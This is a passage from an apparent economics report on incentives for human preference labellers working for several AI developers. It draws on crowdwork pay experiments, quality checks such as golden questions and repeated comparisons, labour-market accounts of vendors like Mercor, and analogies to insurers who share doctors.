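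Shared records also make wrongful dismissals more costly. Suppose a buyer has a 2 percent chance each week of wrongly dismissing a careful labeller. If the labeller can earn $780 elsewhere, this risk costs $8 a week on average (0.02 × 20 × $20). If the dismissal follows the labeller to other platforms and cuts alternative earnings to $600, the risk costs $80 a week. Buyers would have to raise pay to compensate, or lose careful labellers along with careless ones. They may also be reluctant to share good records, since a rival could use them to hire away their best labellers.

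## Studies and experiments on whether pay changes labelling quality

A second buyer can undermine an incentive only if the incentive already works. In randomised experiments, bonuses for quality improved crowd workers' output on some tasks and made no difference on others. Bonuses are harder to apply to preference labels because a buyer often cannot tell which labellers have earned them. All of these studies have a single buyer, so any conclusion about a second buyer is an inference.

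### Paying more and paying for quality

Most of the pay experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where buyers post short tasks and workers choose among them. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes two early ones by Mason and Watts (2009), who paid a fixed amount per task and let people do as many tasks as they liked. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but did not improve the quality of their work. The linear model predicts this result when the incentive rate on quality is zero. If labellers behave the same way, a developer that raises its pay per task will draw hours away from its rivals without getting more careful work.

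*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses that depended on quality. The researchers inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread it. One group could earn another dollar by finding at least 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. A second group received the extra dollar whatever they found, and a control group received only the 50 cents.

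Workers offered the quality bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than the control group. Paying every worker the dollar unconditionally had the same effect, but total pay averaged $1.50 per worker, compared with 97 cents with the quality bonus.

The effect of the unconditional dollar is surprising given Mason and Watts's findings. Ho and colleagues' suggested explanation is that workers never regard their pay as fully guaranteed. A buyer on Mechanical Turk can reject a piece of work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating. To test this explanation, the researchers promised half the workers in each group that they would be paid if they found at least one mistake. The promise reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5 in the control group and by 1.3 in the group with the unconditional dollar. It made no significant difference to workers who already had a quality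 target.

This result is relevant to the theory of shared reputations because other buyers use approval ratings to screen applicants. For example, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling with help from language models, recruited only people with ratings of at least 95 percent on the research platform Prolific. A worker rejected by one buyer can therefore lose jobs with others. The proofreading experiment cannot separate the fear of a lower rating from the fear of losing 50 cents. If the rating matters, a second buyer would strengthen the first buyer's incentives, but only if it used the same platform.

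### Which tasks and bonuses work

Ho and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three other tasks and compared the results with how work quality in the control group varied with time spent.

| Task | Workers | Effect of a $1 quality bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 1.3 more mistakes found | Yes |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | More correct answers | Yes |
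| Copying handwriting | 220 | No significant effect | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No significant effect | No |

The bonus improved quality only in tasks where spending more time was associated with better results. In the handwriting task, the control group was already 95 percent accurate and had little room to improve. In the transcription task, accuracy was only 75 percent, but trying harder apparently didn't help workers who could not make out a word.

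Labelling probably includes both tasks where spending more time improves the work and tasks where it doesn't. A labeller who spends longer checking the citations in an answer will find more errors, but one who has read two equally good poems may gain nothing from rereading them. Ho and colleagues suggest a cheap test: pay a small group a fixed amount and see whether those who take longer do better. If they don't, the buyer has no useful incentive that a rival could undermine, although a rival could still hire away the most able labellers.

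The size of the bonus matters too. In further proofreading tests, a bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, and workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar of bonus. This may explain the weak results for quality bonuses in Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, where the bonus was 3 cents on top of base pay of 30 cents. They compared 14 financial and social schemes, and the most successful tied pay to other workers' answers. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers under the two best schemes averaged almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08.

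The buyer's description of the pass mark mattered more than its exact level. Targets of 25 and 75 percent of the mistakes that others found gave similar results, while a target of 100 percent produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. But workers with the 25 percent target found 1.9 more mistakes than workers who had to find five, although the two targets were practically the same because the article contained 20 mistakes. The workers did not know this total, and some may have worked harder because they were unsure what would be enough. A second buyer could remove this uncertainty if both buyers used the same pass mark and labellers learned it from one project before starting the other.

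These experiments paid people small sums for a few minutes' work, and none involved expert labellers. Someone who earns most of their income from labelling has more to lose from a failed check, and may also have professional reasons to do the job well. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, still advises researchers to test bonuses in a pilot and warns that large ones may not produce better work.

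### A bonus that changes between tasks

Yin and colleagues come closest to testing how one contract affects another. Their workers did two tasks of the same kind in a row, each with a base payment of 1 cent and a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for good performance. In one experiment, each task was to find five differences between two pictures. In the other, workers had three minutes to click a moving target more than 400 times. The analysis covers 1,000 workers in each experiment.

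When the bonus was the same for both tasks, its size made no detectable difference to quality. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment, so it may already have been enough to get people's full effort. Every group had a bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether bonuses helped at all.

Changing the bonus between tasks did affect quality. Some workers were offered a 32-cent bonus for the first pair of pictures and 4 cents for the second. From the first pair to the second, their score fell by 0.6 differences more than the score of workers offered 4 cents for both. Most of this gap probably arose in the second task, when both groups had the same 4-cent bonus, because the size of the bonus had no detectable effect on the first. A cut from 16 cents to 4 had about half the effect, and a cut from 8 to 4 had no significant effect. Yin and colleagues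 attribute this to anchoring, in which people judge a payment against the first one they saw.

If this also happens between buyers, a labeller who comes from a rival's better-paid project may take less care with a developer's work even though that developer's contract has not changed. The multitask models omit this effect, which could link two contracts even if their tasks were unrelated.

The effect may be smaller in practice. In the experiment, a single employer changed the bonus within minutes, which may have felt like a pay cut, whereas labellers may expect different buyers to pay different rates. Yin and colleagues also excluded the roughly one-fifth of workers who could not correctly say afterwards whether the bonus had changed, so the remaining workers were those most likely to react to a change.

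### Expert checks of preference labels

The researchers who ran the proofreading experiment knew where the mistakes were, but an expert who redoes a preference comparison may honestly disagree with a careful labeller. Liu and colleagues calculate how much this weakens the check. If a share p of careful labellers would prefer the first response, a share q of experts would prefer it, and the labeller treats a share η of comparisons carefully, the chance that labeller and expert agree is

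1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

If careful labellers and experts both split 60 to 40, a careful labeller agrees with the expert 52 percent of the time and a coin-flipper 50 percent, so comparing their answers with the expert's gives almost no information about who was careful. If both split 90 to 10, the careful labeller agrees 82 percent of the time, and the comparison is much more informative.

Asking a labeller to make the same comparison twice avoids the problem, because people with unusual tastes can still answer consistently. To allow for honest inconsistency, Liu and colleagues assume that even a careful labeller answers at random with a small probability δ, so the two answers match with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

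The next table applies these formulas with δ = 0.02, the value in their main calculations. The last column shows how many checks a buyer would need to estimate η to within about 10 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, when the true value is 0.8.

| Method | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Agreement if η = 1 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, opinions split 60–40 | 52% | 52% | about 250,000 |
| Expert, opinions split 90–10 | 76% | 82% | about 720 |
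| Same labeller, asked twice | 89% | 99% | about 160 |

The earlier figure of 100 to 500 expert checks is a lower limit for the easier task of telling two levels of care apart, and it assumes that the buyer knows how opinions split on every comparison. Even 160 repeats are a lot for someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, but the buyer doesn't need experts to do them.

A second buyer could make the first buyer's expert checks less informative by teaching labellers a different standard. Suppose the first buyer's experts prefer the more detailed response 90 percent of the time, but labellers have learned on the second buyer's project to favour brevity and choose the detailed one only 40 percent of the time. A fully careful labeller would then agree with the expert 42 percent of the time, less often than someone flipping a coin. A bonus for agreement would reward carelessness until the labellers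 learned the experts' standard.

### Paying labellers for consistency

In Liu and colleagues' pass-or-fail contract, the labeller earns the bonus if at least k of n repeated answers match. A labeller who knows the rule will aim a little above the pass mark, because further care hardly changes the chance of getting the bonus. With more repeats, the result depends less on luck, so the labeller can safely aim closer to the mark. This is why extra checks improve the contract so slowly. If labellers could choose only between a few distinct levels of care, the buyer's loss would shrink exponentially with the number of checks.

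Liu and colleagues use the real preference datasets PKU, HelpSteer, Ultra and Skywork. They take the probability that people prefer each response from the data or estimate it with a reward model. Opinion is close to evenly split on most comparisons in PKU, while in Skywork it is mostly clear. Repeats distinguished careful from careless labellers better than expert checks did over a wide range of sample sizes, with the largest advantage on PKU. In simulated contracts, repeats also brought the buyer closer to what it could achieve if it saw quality directly.

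The datasets show how much people disagree, but the labellers' response to the bonus comes from assumptions about how they weigh effort and risk. The results are therefore good evidence about measurement but weak evidence about whether real labellers would work harder. Some projects do pay for consistency. *CRACKS* (2024) paid people on Mechanical Turk to label geological faults in 400 images. Each worker could earn $71.20 for the whole job, plus $1 for each batch in which their consistency score passed a threshold, up to $20 in bonuses. This shows that such a bonus is practical, but not whether it improved the labels.

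The method also relies on careless labellers answering at random. A labeller who always picks the longer response will give the same answer whenever a comparison is repeated, and will look more careful than one who thinks about each comparison.

A second buyer would probably do less damage to this method than to expert checks, because there is no answer key to leak. The method only compares a labeller's answer with the one they gave before. The main danger is that labellers confuse one project with another. If switching between two buyers' instructions raised δ from 0.02 to 0.2, the number of repeats in the last row of the table would rise from 160 to about 370. Buyers who paid for the same comparisons could use each other's copies as repeats if their instructions were the same and they were willing to share the answers.

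### Golden questions

When some comparisons have clear answers, a buyer can use them as golden questions to check labellers' work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a good golden question must have a nearly certain answer and must look like the rest of the work. If opinion is divided, a labeller may give the wrong answer in good faith. If the question is easy to recognise, labellers can answer it carefully and guess on the rest.

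The buyer can find such questions with a reward model, which estimates the probability p that people prefer the first response. The buyer picks the comparisons with the highest certainty, 2|p − 1/2|, and experts can then remove unsuitable ones. The researchers checked the method on six preference datasets. On most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90 percent of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the highest certainty.

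They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The golden questions looked like the others for 45 people, while for the other 45 the same two questions included an instruction to choose a particular response, as attention checks in surveys often do.

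| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven if both right | Accuracy if at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated accurate from inaccurate workers better, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by about 4 points, or less than a third of one question out of seven, in groups of 45. The experiment shows that people who fail golden questions also tend to make more mistakes elsewhere. It does not show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because both groups could earn it.

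Two questions are too few for regular use, since someone flipping a coin would get both right a quarter of the time. The golden-questions paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred, partly because a small set is easier for labellers to game. Its two criteria also conflict somewhat, because in a dataset where most comparisons are close, the ones with obvious answers stand out. A labeller could answer those correctly at a glance and guess on the hard ones, which most need care.

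A second buyer could do the most harm to checks that use golden questions, whose answers are already known. Two developers who apply the same reward model to the same public dataset will choose the same golden questions, and a vendor may reuse its set for several clients. Labellers who work for both developers will then see the questions again, and may recognise or share them. If they know the answers to half the golden questions, their care affects only the other half, so the buyer must double the bonus for each correct answer to give them the same reason to be careful. Doubling the bonus on half as many uncertain answers doubles the variance of their pay, and with it the risk premium in the linear model. The buyer also pays the higher bonus for answers that took no effort, though it could recover that money by lowering the fixed fee.

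New questions would solve the problem, but buyers who use the same set may each wait for the others to pay for them.

### Labels made by chatbots

The pay experiments date from before chatbots were widely available, when a careless worker's main options were to guess or to hurry. Labellers can now paste a task into a chatbot, which takes little effort and produces plausible work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33 and 46 percent of the workers on a small summarising task on Mechanical Turk had used a language model. We can't infer from that estimate how many of today's specialist labellers do the same, because chatbots have improved greatly since then and summarising is different from comparing responses.

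The monitoring methods above were not designed to catch labellers who answer with a chatbot. The buyer picks golden questions whose answers a reward model is almost certain of, so a good chatbot should usually get them right too. A chatbot that reliably gives the same answer to the same question will also pass a consistency check. When an expert checks the work, the chatbot may do better than a careful person. If 90 percent of careful labellers and 90 percent of experts prefer the same response, a chatbot that always picks that response agrees with the expert 90 percent of the time, while a careful human agrees 82 percent of the time.

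Unlike coin-flipping, using a chatbot that always chooses the popular response removes the minority's choices from the data, so a reward model overstates how strongly people prefer that response. A bonus based on any of these checks could make the problem worse by rewarding labellers who use a chatbot.

A second buyer would probably make labellers more tempted to automate their work, because a method that works on one project takes little effort to adapt to another. A labeller who automates can accept more projects than one person could do carefully, so buyers no longer compete for limited attention as they do in the multitask models. If many labellers use the same chatbot, several developers may each end up paying for the same model's preferences.

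## What is known of the labelling market

Which model of competing buyers applies to labelling depends on how developers buy labels and how vendors pay for them. In most accounts published as of late 2026, workers earn hourly pay that does not rise with quality, and careless workers mainly risk getting no more work. This fits the models of dismissal better than the models of bonuses. Developers and vendors publish little about their contracts, so much of the evidence comes from workers who chose to speak.

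### Shared vendors

Leading developers buy from the same vendors. Zeff (2025) reported in TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all customers of Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Six months later, Bindley (2026) named the same three in the *Wall Street Journal* as present or past clients. According to TBPN's interview digest, *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025), the company works with six of the "Magnificent 7", the largest US technology companies. That count is Mercor's own, and it does not show what each client buys.

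Each developer also uses several vendors. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 vendors each on a list of 30. Google and Microsoft may not have any of these vendors in common, but another company was linked to more than 15, so it must share at least one with each of them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a passage about Claude 3 in which Anthropic states that several platforms engage and manage the people who label its data.

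Several companies may stand between a labeller and the developer. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report on US labellers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, describes how GlobalLogic, a vendor for Google, hires some people directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. Vendors also supply each other. Felicis, an investment firm, recounts that Mercor first provided more than 1,000 engineers to Scale AI, another vendor, for work with leading developers. The engineers complained of missed pay and a badly run platform, and Mercor began selling directly to customers. Problems like these can weaken a labeller's incentives even when only one developer is buying.

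This makes it hard to count a labeller's buyers. A labeller who works only through Mercor may label for OpenAI one month and Meta the next, while one who works on two platforms may have a single buyer, because a developer can spread one project across several vendors. *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), which WIRED co-published, describes 20 labelling contracts on five platforms in eight months. One project Fowler joined employed several thousand people across multiple platforms, so the number of developers behind the 20 contracts is unknown.

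### How many labellers have several buyers

No public figure shows what share of labellers multi-home, meaning they work for more than one buyer or platform in the same period. UCLA Anderson Review describes a survey of online workers who together named 20 platforms besides Mechanical Turk. The researchers deliberately sought people active on several platforms, so the survey cannot show how common they are.

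AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US labellers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Thirty-seven percent had one other job and 18 percent had two or more. The other jobs may not have involved labelling, so the combined 55 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of respondents who worked for several labelling platforms. This assumes that people who used several platforms counted each one as a job.

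The respondents also selected themselves. TechEquity and AWU-CWA posted the questionnaire for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on social media and circulated it through worker networks. They told readers in the introduction that the results would inform policy and support worker organisations, which probably appealed most to people with complaints. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but we can't calculate one for a self-selected sample. The survey is therefore good evidence that a practice exists but weak evidence of how common it is. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) recruited the Kenyan data workers it surveyed through a workers' collective, so its survey has the same limitation.

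Labellers can also serve several buyers one after another. *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset, used 30 labellers in Beijing who had substantial experience labelling for leading commercial models. They worked eight hours a day, Monday to Friday, which left little time for a second buyer. They could still bring skills and habits from earlier projects, as in the models where k is negative.

### One labeller's projects

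Fowler, a television writer short of work, got her first labelling contract in September 2025 after, by her account, ten applications and 20 unpaid hours of tests. The job paid $52 an hour for grading a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 and justifying each grade, preferably in words copied from the guidelines. It was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week and pay about $9,000 in total. It ended without notice after two weeks of about ten hours each, earning her $1,040. Counting the hours she spent on tests, she earned $26 an hour.

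Four weeks later she got an "expert" contract at $70 an hour. She had expected to earn between $500 and $1,000 a week, but by 1 December she had made $180. The main batch of tasks arrived shortly before Christmas, and other people finished it while a technical fault kept her out. She then joined a $16-an-hour project but lost her place after missing an onboarding quiz. By February 2026 she had lasted five weeks on a video-labelling project by working every spare hour and choosing clips nobody else wanted. Between February and April she started and lost seven projects on four platforms.

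One writer's experience can't show what is typical, and Fowler is a fierce critic of the industry. But her account conflicts with an assumption in most of the models, that the labeller sees every buyer's offer before deciding how hard to work. Fowler mostly went from one buyer to the next, and kept applying for other projects because any of them might stop. She couldn't know whether a rival buyer would later have work for her, or on what terms.

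### Hourly pay and deadlines

Vendors often advertise an hourly rate. Gad Allon notes in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* that Mercor or its client sets the rate for each role, without the bidding common on freelance sites. Other platforms pay by the task. None of the workers in these accounts describes a cash bonus for accuracy.

Quality affects who gets more work. On Fowler's video project, managers promised a "golden batch" of tasks to people who consistently scored 5 out of 5 and worked quickly, and threatened to remove those who consistently scored below about 2. Some high scorers became reviewers, but one of them told Fowler the promotion brought no extra money. Another project promised its top 20 percent of workers a badge on their profiles, which might help them find their next project sooner.

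Hourly pay can also become pay per task when the paid time for each task is capped. A labeller at Telus, a vendor that works for Google, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that labellers had five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, and that anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. At $14 an hour, a labeller earns $1.17 for the check either way, so taking ten minutes to check more carefully reduces their pay to $7 an hour. A former worker at Outlier, another platform, said that tasks expired unpaid if they took too long.

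Vendors measure speed well and care badly, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem. In the survey, 69 percent of respondents had target times, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. Competition may add to the pressure. One worker recalled a manager telling staff to get their times down because the company had not yet secured the project. If that is common, vendors competing for a developer's business reduce care by cutting the time for each task, even when no rival developer offers a bonus.

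Some managers may not want extra effort from labellers. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said that when raters did not know something, managers told them to ask Google's Gemini chatbot instead of spending an hour on research. Better incentives for the labeller would not solve this, because the labeller is doing what the vendor asked.

### Pay by field and platform

Pay varies widely, though the highest figures come from advertisements. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives the top of an advertised range but does not report how many lawyers earned that rate or how many hours of work they got. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists.

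| Group | Hourly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US labellers, 2025 (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) | $15 median | 137 workers' reports |
| – part-time employees | $14.60 median | Same survey |
| – full-time employees | $21.00 median | Same survey |
| – independent contractors | $20.50 median | 21 workers' reports |
| Full-time labellers in Beijing, 2025 (*InterMT*) | $8.56 to $10.23 | Employer's estimate |
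| One US-based writer, 2025–26 (Fowler) | $16 to $70 | Her own contracts |
| Mercor workers, 2026 (Fowler) | $105 average | Company statement |
| Civil rights attorneys, 2026 (EconoTimes) | Up to $400 | Job listings |

Mercor's $105 is seven times the survey's $15, but the same person could not necessarily earn seven times as much by changing platforms. Mercor recruits many specialists, and a few highly paid ones can raise an average a good deal. The largest groups in the survey worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. None of these sources compares pay for the same task on different platforms.

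The closest comparison comes from a single vendor, Mercor. Business Insider reported that in November 2025 Mercor told thousands of people that a project for Meta was ending, and soon offered them similar work at $16 an hour, $5 (24 percent) less than before. No public figures show whether the quality of the labels changed after the cut. Yin and colleagues saw no clear effect on quality when a bonus fell by half, but Mercor cut people's basic pay.

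### What buyers can see

Vendors check work in several ways. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company rates people each week on quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker reported a 97 percent accuracy target. On Fowler's video project, a separate group of reviewers scored the work. Many projects time each task. Some vendors require software that records what workers do on their computers, which can show whether someone is typing but not whether they are thinking about the answer.

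The checks can be very noisy. Fowler's reviewers marked people down for writing "red" instead of "maroon", and scores fell no matter how hard people worked. An Outlier worker with expertise in business described being marked down by a reviewer who had none. In the linear model, noise like this is a reason to make pay depend less on the score.

Of the survey's respondents, 14 percent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, 50 percent found them somewhat unclear and 36 percent found them very unclear. Workers who don't know why a reviewer rejected their work cannot learn to do it better. Vague standards don't always reduce effort, and an unclear pass mark may have helped in Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment, but those workers knew what counted as a mistake.

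Developers have not always used quality scores to choose labellers. *Decoding Alignment* quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers selected the most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk and did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. Practice may have changed since then. The public accounts do not show how much of each labeller's record vendors now share with developers.

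### Secrecy, reputation and resale

Some labellers know which developer they work for and others do not. The raters at Telus and GlobalLogic knew they were working on Google products, and a friend of Fowler's evaluated scripts for OpenAI. Fowler's managers referred only to "The Client". *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes a recruiting email that described Mercor's customers as "the research teams behind leading AI models".

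Keeping developers' identities secret does not undermine the basic models, because a labeller can respond to two pay offers without knowing who is behind them. The secrecy matters more for reputation. A worker for Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that non-disclosure agreements keep useful detail off people's résumés. That weakens the incentive from career concerns. A vendor can get round this within its own platform, because it knows how each person performed for each client. If a badge earned on one developer's project leads to work on another's, the prospect of that work strengthens the incentive to do well on the first project. None of these accounts describes a record that follows labellers from one vendor to another.

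Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether several developers pay for the same labels. The contracts between vendors and developers are not public, and the workers and reporters cited here do not describe a vendor reselling one client's labels to another. The class actions against Mercor that Bindley reported don't settle the question, because they followed a data breach and concern workers' personal data. A resold rubric for grading legal advice could help any developer, but a resold comparison between two answers from one developer's unreleased model may be of little use to a rival.

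### Competition for hours

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66 percent of labellers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent received pay when there was nothing to do. A second buyer could fill those hours without reducing the effort workers give the first.

The conflict comes when two projects have work at once. Tasks often go to whoever is quickest, and Fowler describes an evening message that threatened to remove anyone who did not complete a first task within 24 hours. A colleague lost a project because illness kept him below its weekly minimum of hours. In the multitask model, k may be close to zero in most weeks and very high on a few nights, and a monthly average would hide this variation.

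Vendors' right to demand so much of people they call independent contractors is in dispute. Mercor says its contractors choose when and how much to work. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits claim that it treats them as employees in practice, partly because it expects a certain number of hours each week. Scale AI paid $12.5 million to settle a similar case while denying liability, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by the law firm King & Siegel. The settlement did not establish how free the workers were to take jobs elsewhere.

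### How projects end and accounts close

Projects often end for reasons unrelated to the labeller. Developers buy data in batches and may pause or cancel a project after seeing how a batch affects the model. Fowler often learned that a project was over when the chat channel and documents disappeared. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as possible.

Short projects weaken the threat of dismissal. Suppose that reviewers on Fowler's first project caught careless work one time in ten, and that a dismissed labeller had no other work. A labeller who was careless from the start would expect to lose about $900 on average if they believed the project would last the promised two months, but $104 if they expected the two weeks it actually lasted. If a second buyer's $16-an-hour project could fill the same hours, the loss would fall further, to $72. In this example, the short project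 weakens the first buyer's incentive far more than the second buyer does.

A vendor can make the threat stronger by closing the worker's whole account. In the survey, 31 percent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. Losing a single project is less serious, because the same platform can hire the worker again. Fowler's 20 contracts came from only five platforms, so at least one platform hired her four or more times.

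The threat also works only if careful people expect to keep their accounts. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their account was suspended for three months until a manager intervened, and suspected that an automated system had flagged it by mistake. Another worker said that companies let people go at random, regardless of how well they had worked. One interviewee knew someone who lost access to nearly $1,000 of earnings when a platform suspended his account, and who got the account back two years later. Earnings that a worker can forfeit act like the deposit that Shapiro and Stiglitz considered, and a platform could abuse them in the same way.

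### Matching the models to the market

No public data show whether people who work for several buyers produce better or worse labels than people who work for one. The US survey did not measure work quality, and the Kenyan researchers compared hours, experience, pay, employment type and exposure to graphic content, but not work quality. Vendors hold scores that could help, but each sees only the work a labeller does for it. The table therefore shows how well each model's assumptions fit the market, not how large any effect is.

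| Assumption | What is observed | How firmly it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Developers share labellers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all bought from Mercor; some people use several platforms | Shared vendors: well established. Share of labellers with several buyers: unknown |
| Every buyer sees the same result (general theory) | Projects are confidential and have their own checks | Probably false for most projects, but contracts are private |
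| Pay rises with measured quality (linear and multitask models) | Hourly or per-task pay; good scores bring more work | Consistent across workers' accounts; no market-wide figures |
| Work for one buyer makes work for another harder (k above zero) | Unpaid waiting in some hours, urgent deadlines in others | Both occur; nobody has measured k |
| Several buyers pay for the same labels (shared-data models) | Projects usually serve one unnamed client; no documented resale | Unknown |
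| Labellers cannot owe the buyer money | Vendors may leave work unpaid or withhold earnings; no reports of charges for poor work | Fairly firm |
| The main penalty is loss of work (dismissal models) | Removals and unpaid suspensions | Practice well established; frequency uncertain |
| Dismissal costs many weeks of pay | Some projects last days or weeks; an account can outlast them | Clear in individual cases; no public data on typical length |
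| Reputation follows the labeller | Badges within a platform; secrecy between platforms | Limited evidence within platforms; none found between them |

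## Shared agents in other markets and in laboratory games

No public study measures how one buyer's contract changes labellers' work for another. The nearest evidence comes from health care, where several insurers may pay the same doctors, and from laboratory games in which people play the buyers. In two US programmes, one insurer's incentives also changed care for patients whose insurers had not paid for the change. A second buyer weakened incentives in one laboratory experiment, but buyers in other games often reached efficient outcomes.

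### Insurers who share doctors

Many US insurers pay doctors a fee for each visit, test or operation. This arrangement, called fee-for-service, gives a medical practice little reason to coordinate care, for example by setting up shared records so that a specialist doesn't repeat a test the family doctor has already ordered. Better coordination would benefit every insurer whose patients use the practice, but the practice has to pay for it and then loses the fees for the tests it avoids.

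Frandsen, Powell and Rebitzer (2019), in *Sticking points*, use a common-agency model to explain why fee-for-service contracts persist. If all the other insurers pay fee-for-service, an insurer that wants better coordination must cover the whole cost of the investment while the others share the benefit, so it may do better to offer weak incentives too. Frandsen and colleagues call this a sticking point. No insurer gains by changing its contract alone, although a different set of contracts would make some parties better off and nobody worse off.

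The model fits familiar features of US health care, including the wide use of fee-for-service payment. That is weaker evidence than observing insurers get stuck with fee-for-service, which may also survive because it is simple to run.

### Training that no buyer will fund alone

The same thing could happen with training for labellers. Suppose a course in checking sources costs a labeller $90 in time and effort, and the better work that follows is worth $50 to each of three buyers. The buyers cannot see whether the labeller has taken the course, but each can offer a bonus for work that only a trained labeller could do. The labeller takes the course if the bonuses total at least $90.

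If nobody offers a bonus, a buyer acting alone would have to pay $90 for a benefit of $50, so none offers one. If each of the three buyers offers $30, a buyer that withdrew would save $30 but lose the $50 benefit, because the labeller would no longer take the course. Both outcomes are equilibria, but each buyer is $20 better off when all three pay.

These two equilibria differ in label quality, unlike those in the shared-data model with unlimited effort. A buyer that expects the others to pay would lose by cutting its own share, so this is not free-riding either. Confidential contracts make that expectation harder to form, because a buyer cannot see whether its rivals have started offering the bonus.

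The outcome depends on the size of the buyers and on whether the labeller can train in small steps.

| Value of training and how it is sold | Can "nobody pays" last? | Can full training last? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 to each of three buyers, single $90 course | Yes | Yes |
| $100 to one buyer and $25 to each of two others, single $90 course | No, the large buyer would pay alone | Yes |
| $50 to each of three buyers, any amount of training up to $90 | Yes | No, each buyer would cut its share |

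The last row shows the case where the benefit rises in proportion to the training. Each dollar of training is then worth $1.67 to the three buyers together but only 56 cents to any one of them, so none will pay for it whatever the others do, which is ordinary free-riding.

Short projects make training harder to fund even if all three buyers are willing, because the labeller has to study first and collect the bonuses later. If the labeller thinks each buyer has an 80 percent chance of still having work for them, three bonuses of $30 are worth $72 on average, which does not cover the cost of training. Each buyer would have to offer $37.50 to cover it. If the chance is below 60 percent, the bonus would have to exceed the $50 that trained work is worth to a buyer, and the labeller will not train in any equilibrium where the buyers pay equally.

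### When one insurer changes its contract

This kind of sticking point can arise only if one buyer's incentives improve the work that other buyers receive. Researchers have tested this in Massachusetts, where seven provider organisations (groups of doctors and hospitals) signed a new contract with the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield in 2009 and four more followed in 2010. The contract set an overall budget for patients' care. Providers risked losing money if they overspent and earned rewards for meeting quality targets (Song, Safran and colleagues, 2012, *The ‘Alternative Quality Contract,’ Based On A Global Budget, Lowered Medical Spending*).

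The contract did not cover patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. McWilliams, Landon and Chernew (2013) asked whether it affected the same providers' Medicare patients anyway. According to WBUR's *Mass. Study* (2013), their comparison ran from 2007 to 2010 and covered older patients for whom Medicare still paid fee-for-service.

Before the contract, these patients cost Medicare $150 more per quarter than the control group. In the contract's second year, the gap was $51. The $99 saving is 3.4 percent of expected spending, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $16 to $183. Nearly three-quarters of it came from outpatient care. In the first year the estimated saving was $34, which could easily be due to chance.

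Providers chose whether to sign, so those that did may already have been planning to cut costs. However, McWilliams and colleagues found that spending in the two groups had been rising at a similar rate beforehand. The second-year estimate can only reflect the seven organisations that joined in 2009, because the data end in 2010. Lower spending also does not necessarily mean better care.

If the contract did cause the saving, Medicare benefited from incentives that Blue Cross paid for. This supports the sticking-point model's premise that the benefits reach other payers, but it does not show that payers were stuck. Blue Cross went ahead without Medicare, much as the large buyer in the table would pay for the course alone.

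A later programme provides a cleaner test, and this time Medicare was the payer that changed its contract. From 2016, Medicare made hospitals in some metropolitan areas accept a single payment for a hip or knee replacement and 90 days of care, while hospitals elsewhere stayed on fee-for-service. Medicare chose the areas at random, which is unusual for its payment experiments, as Kim and Jacobson (2023) point out in *The Spillover Effects of Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR) Model*. Hospitals that were already improving therefore could not select themselves into the programme.

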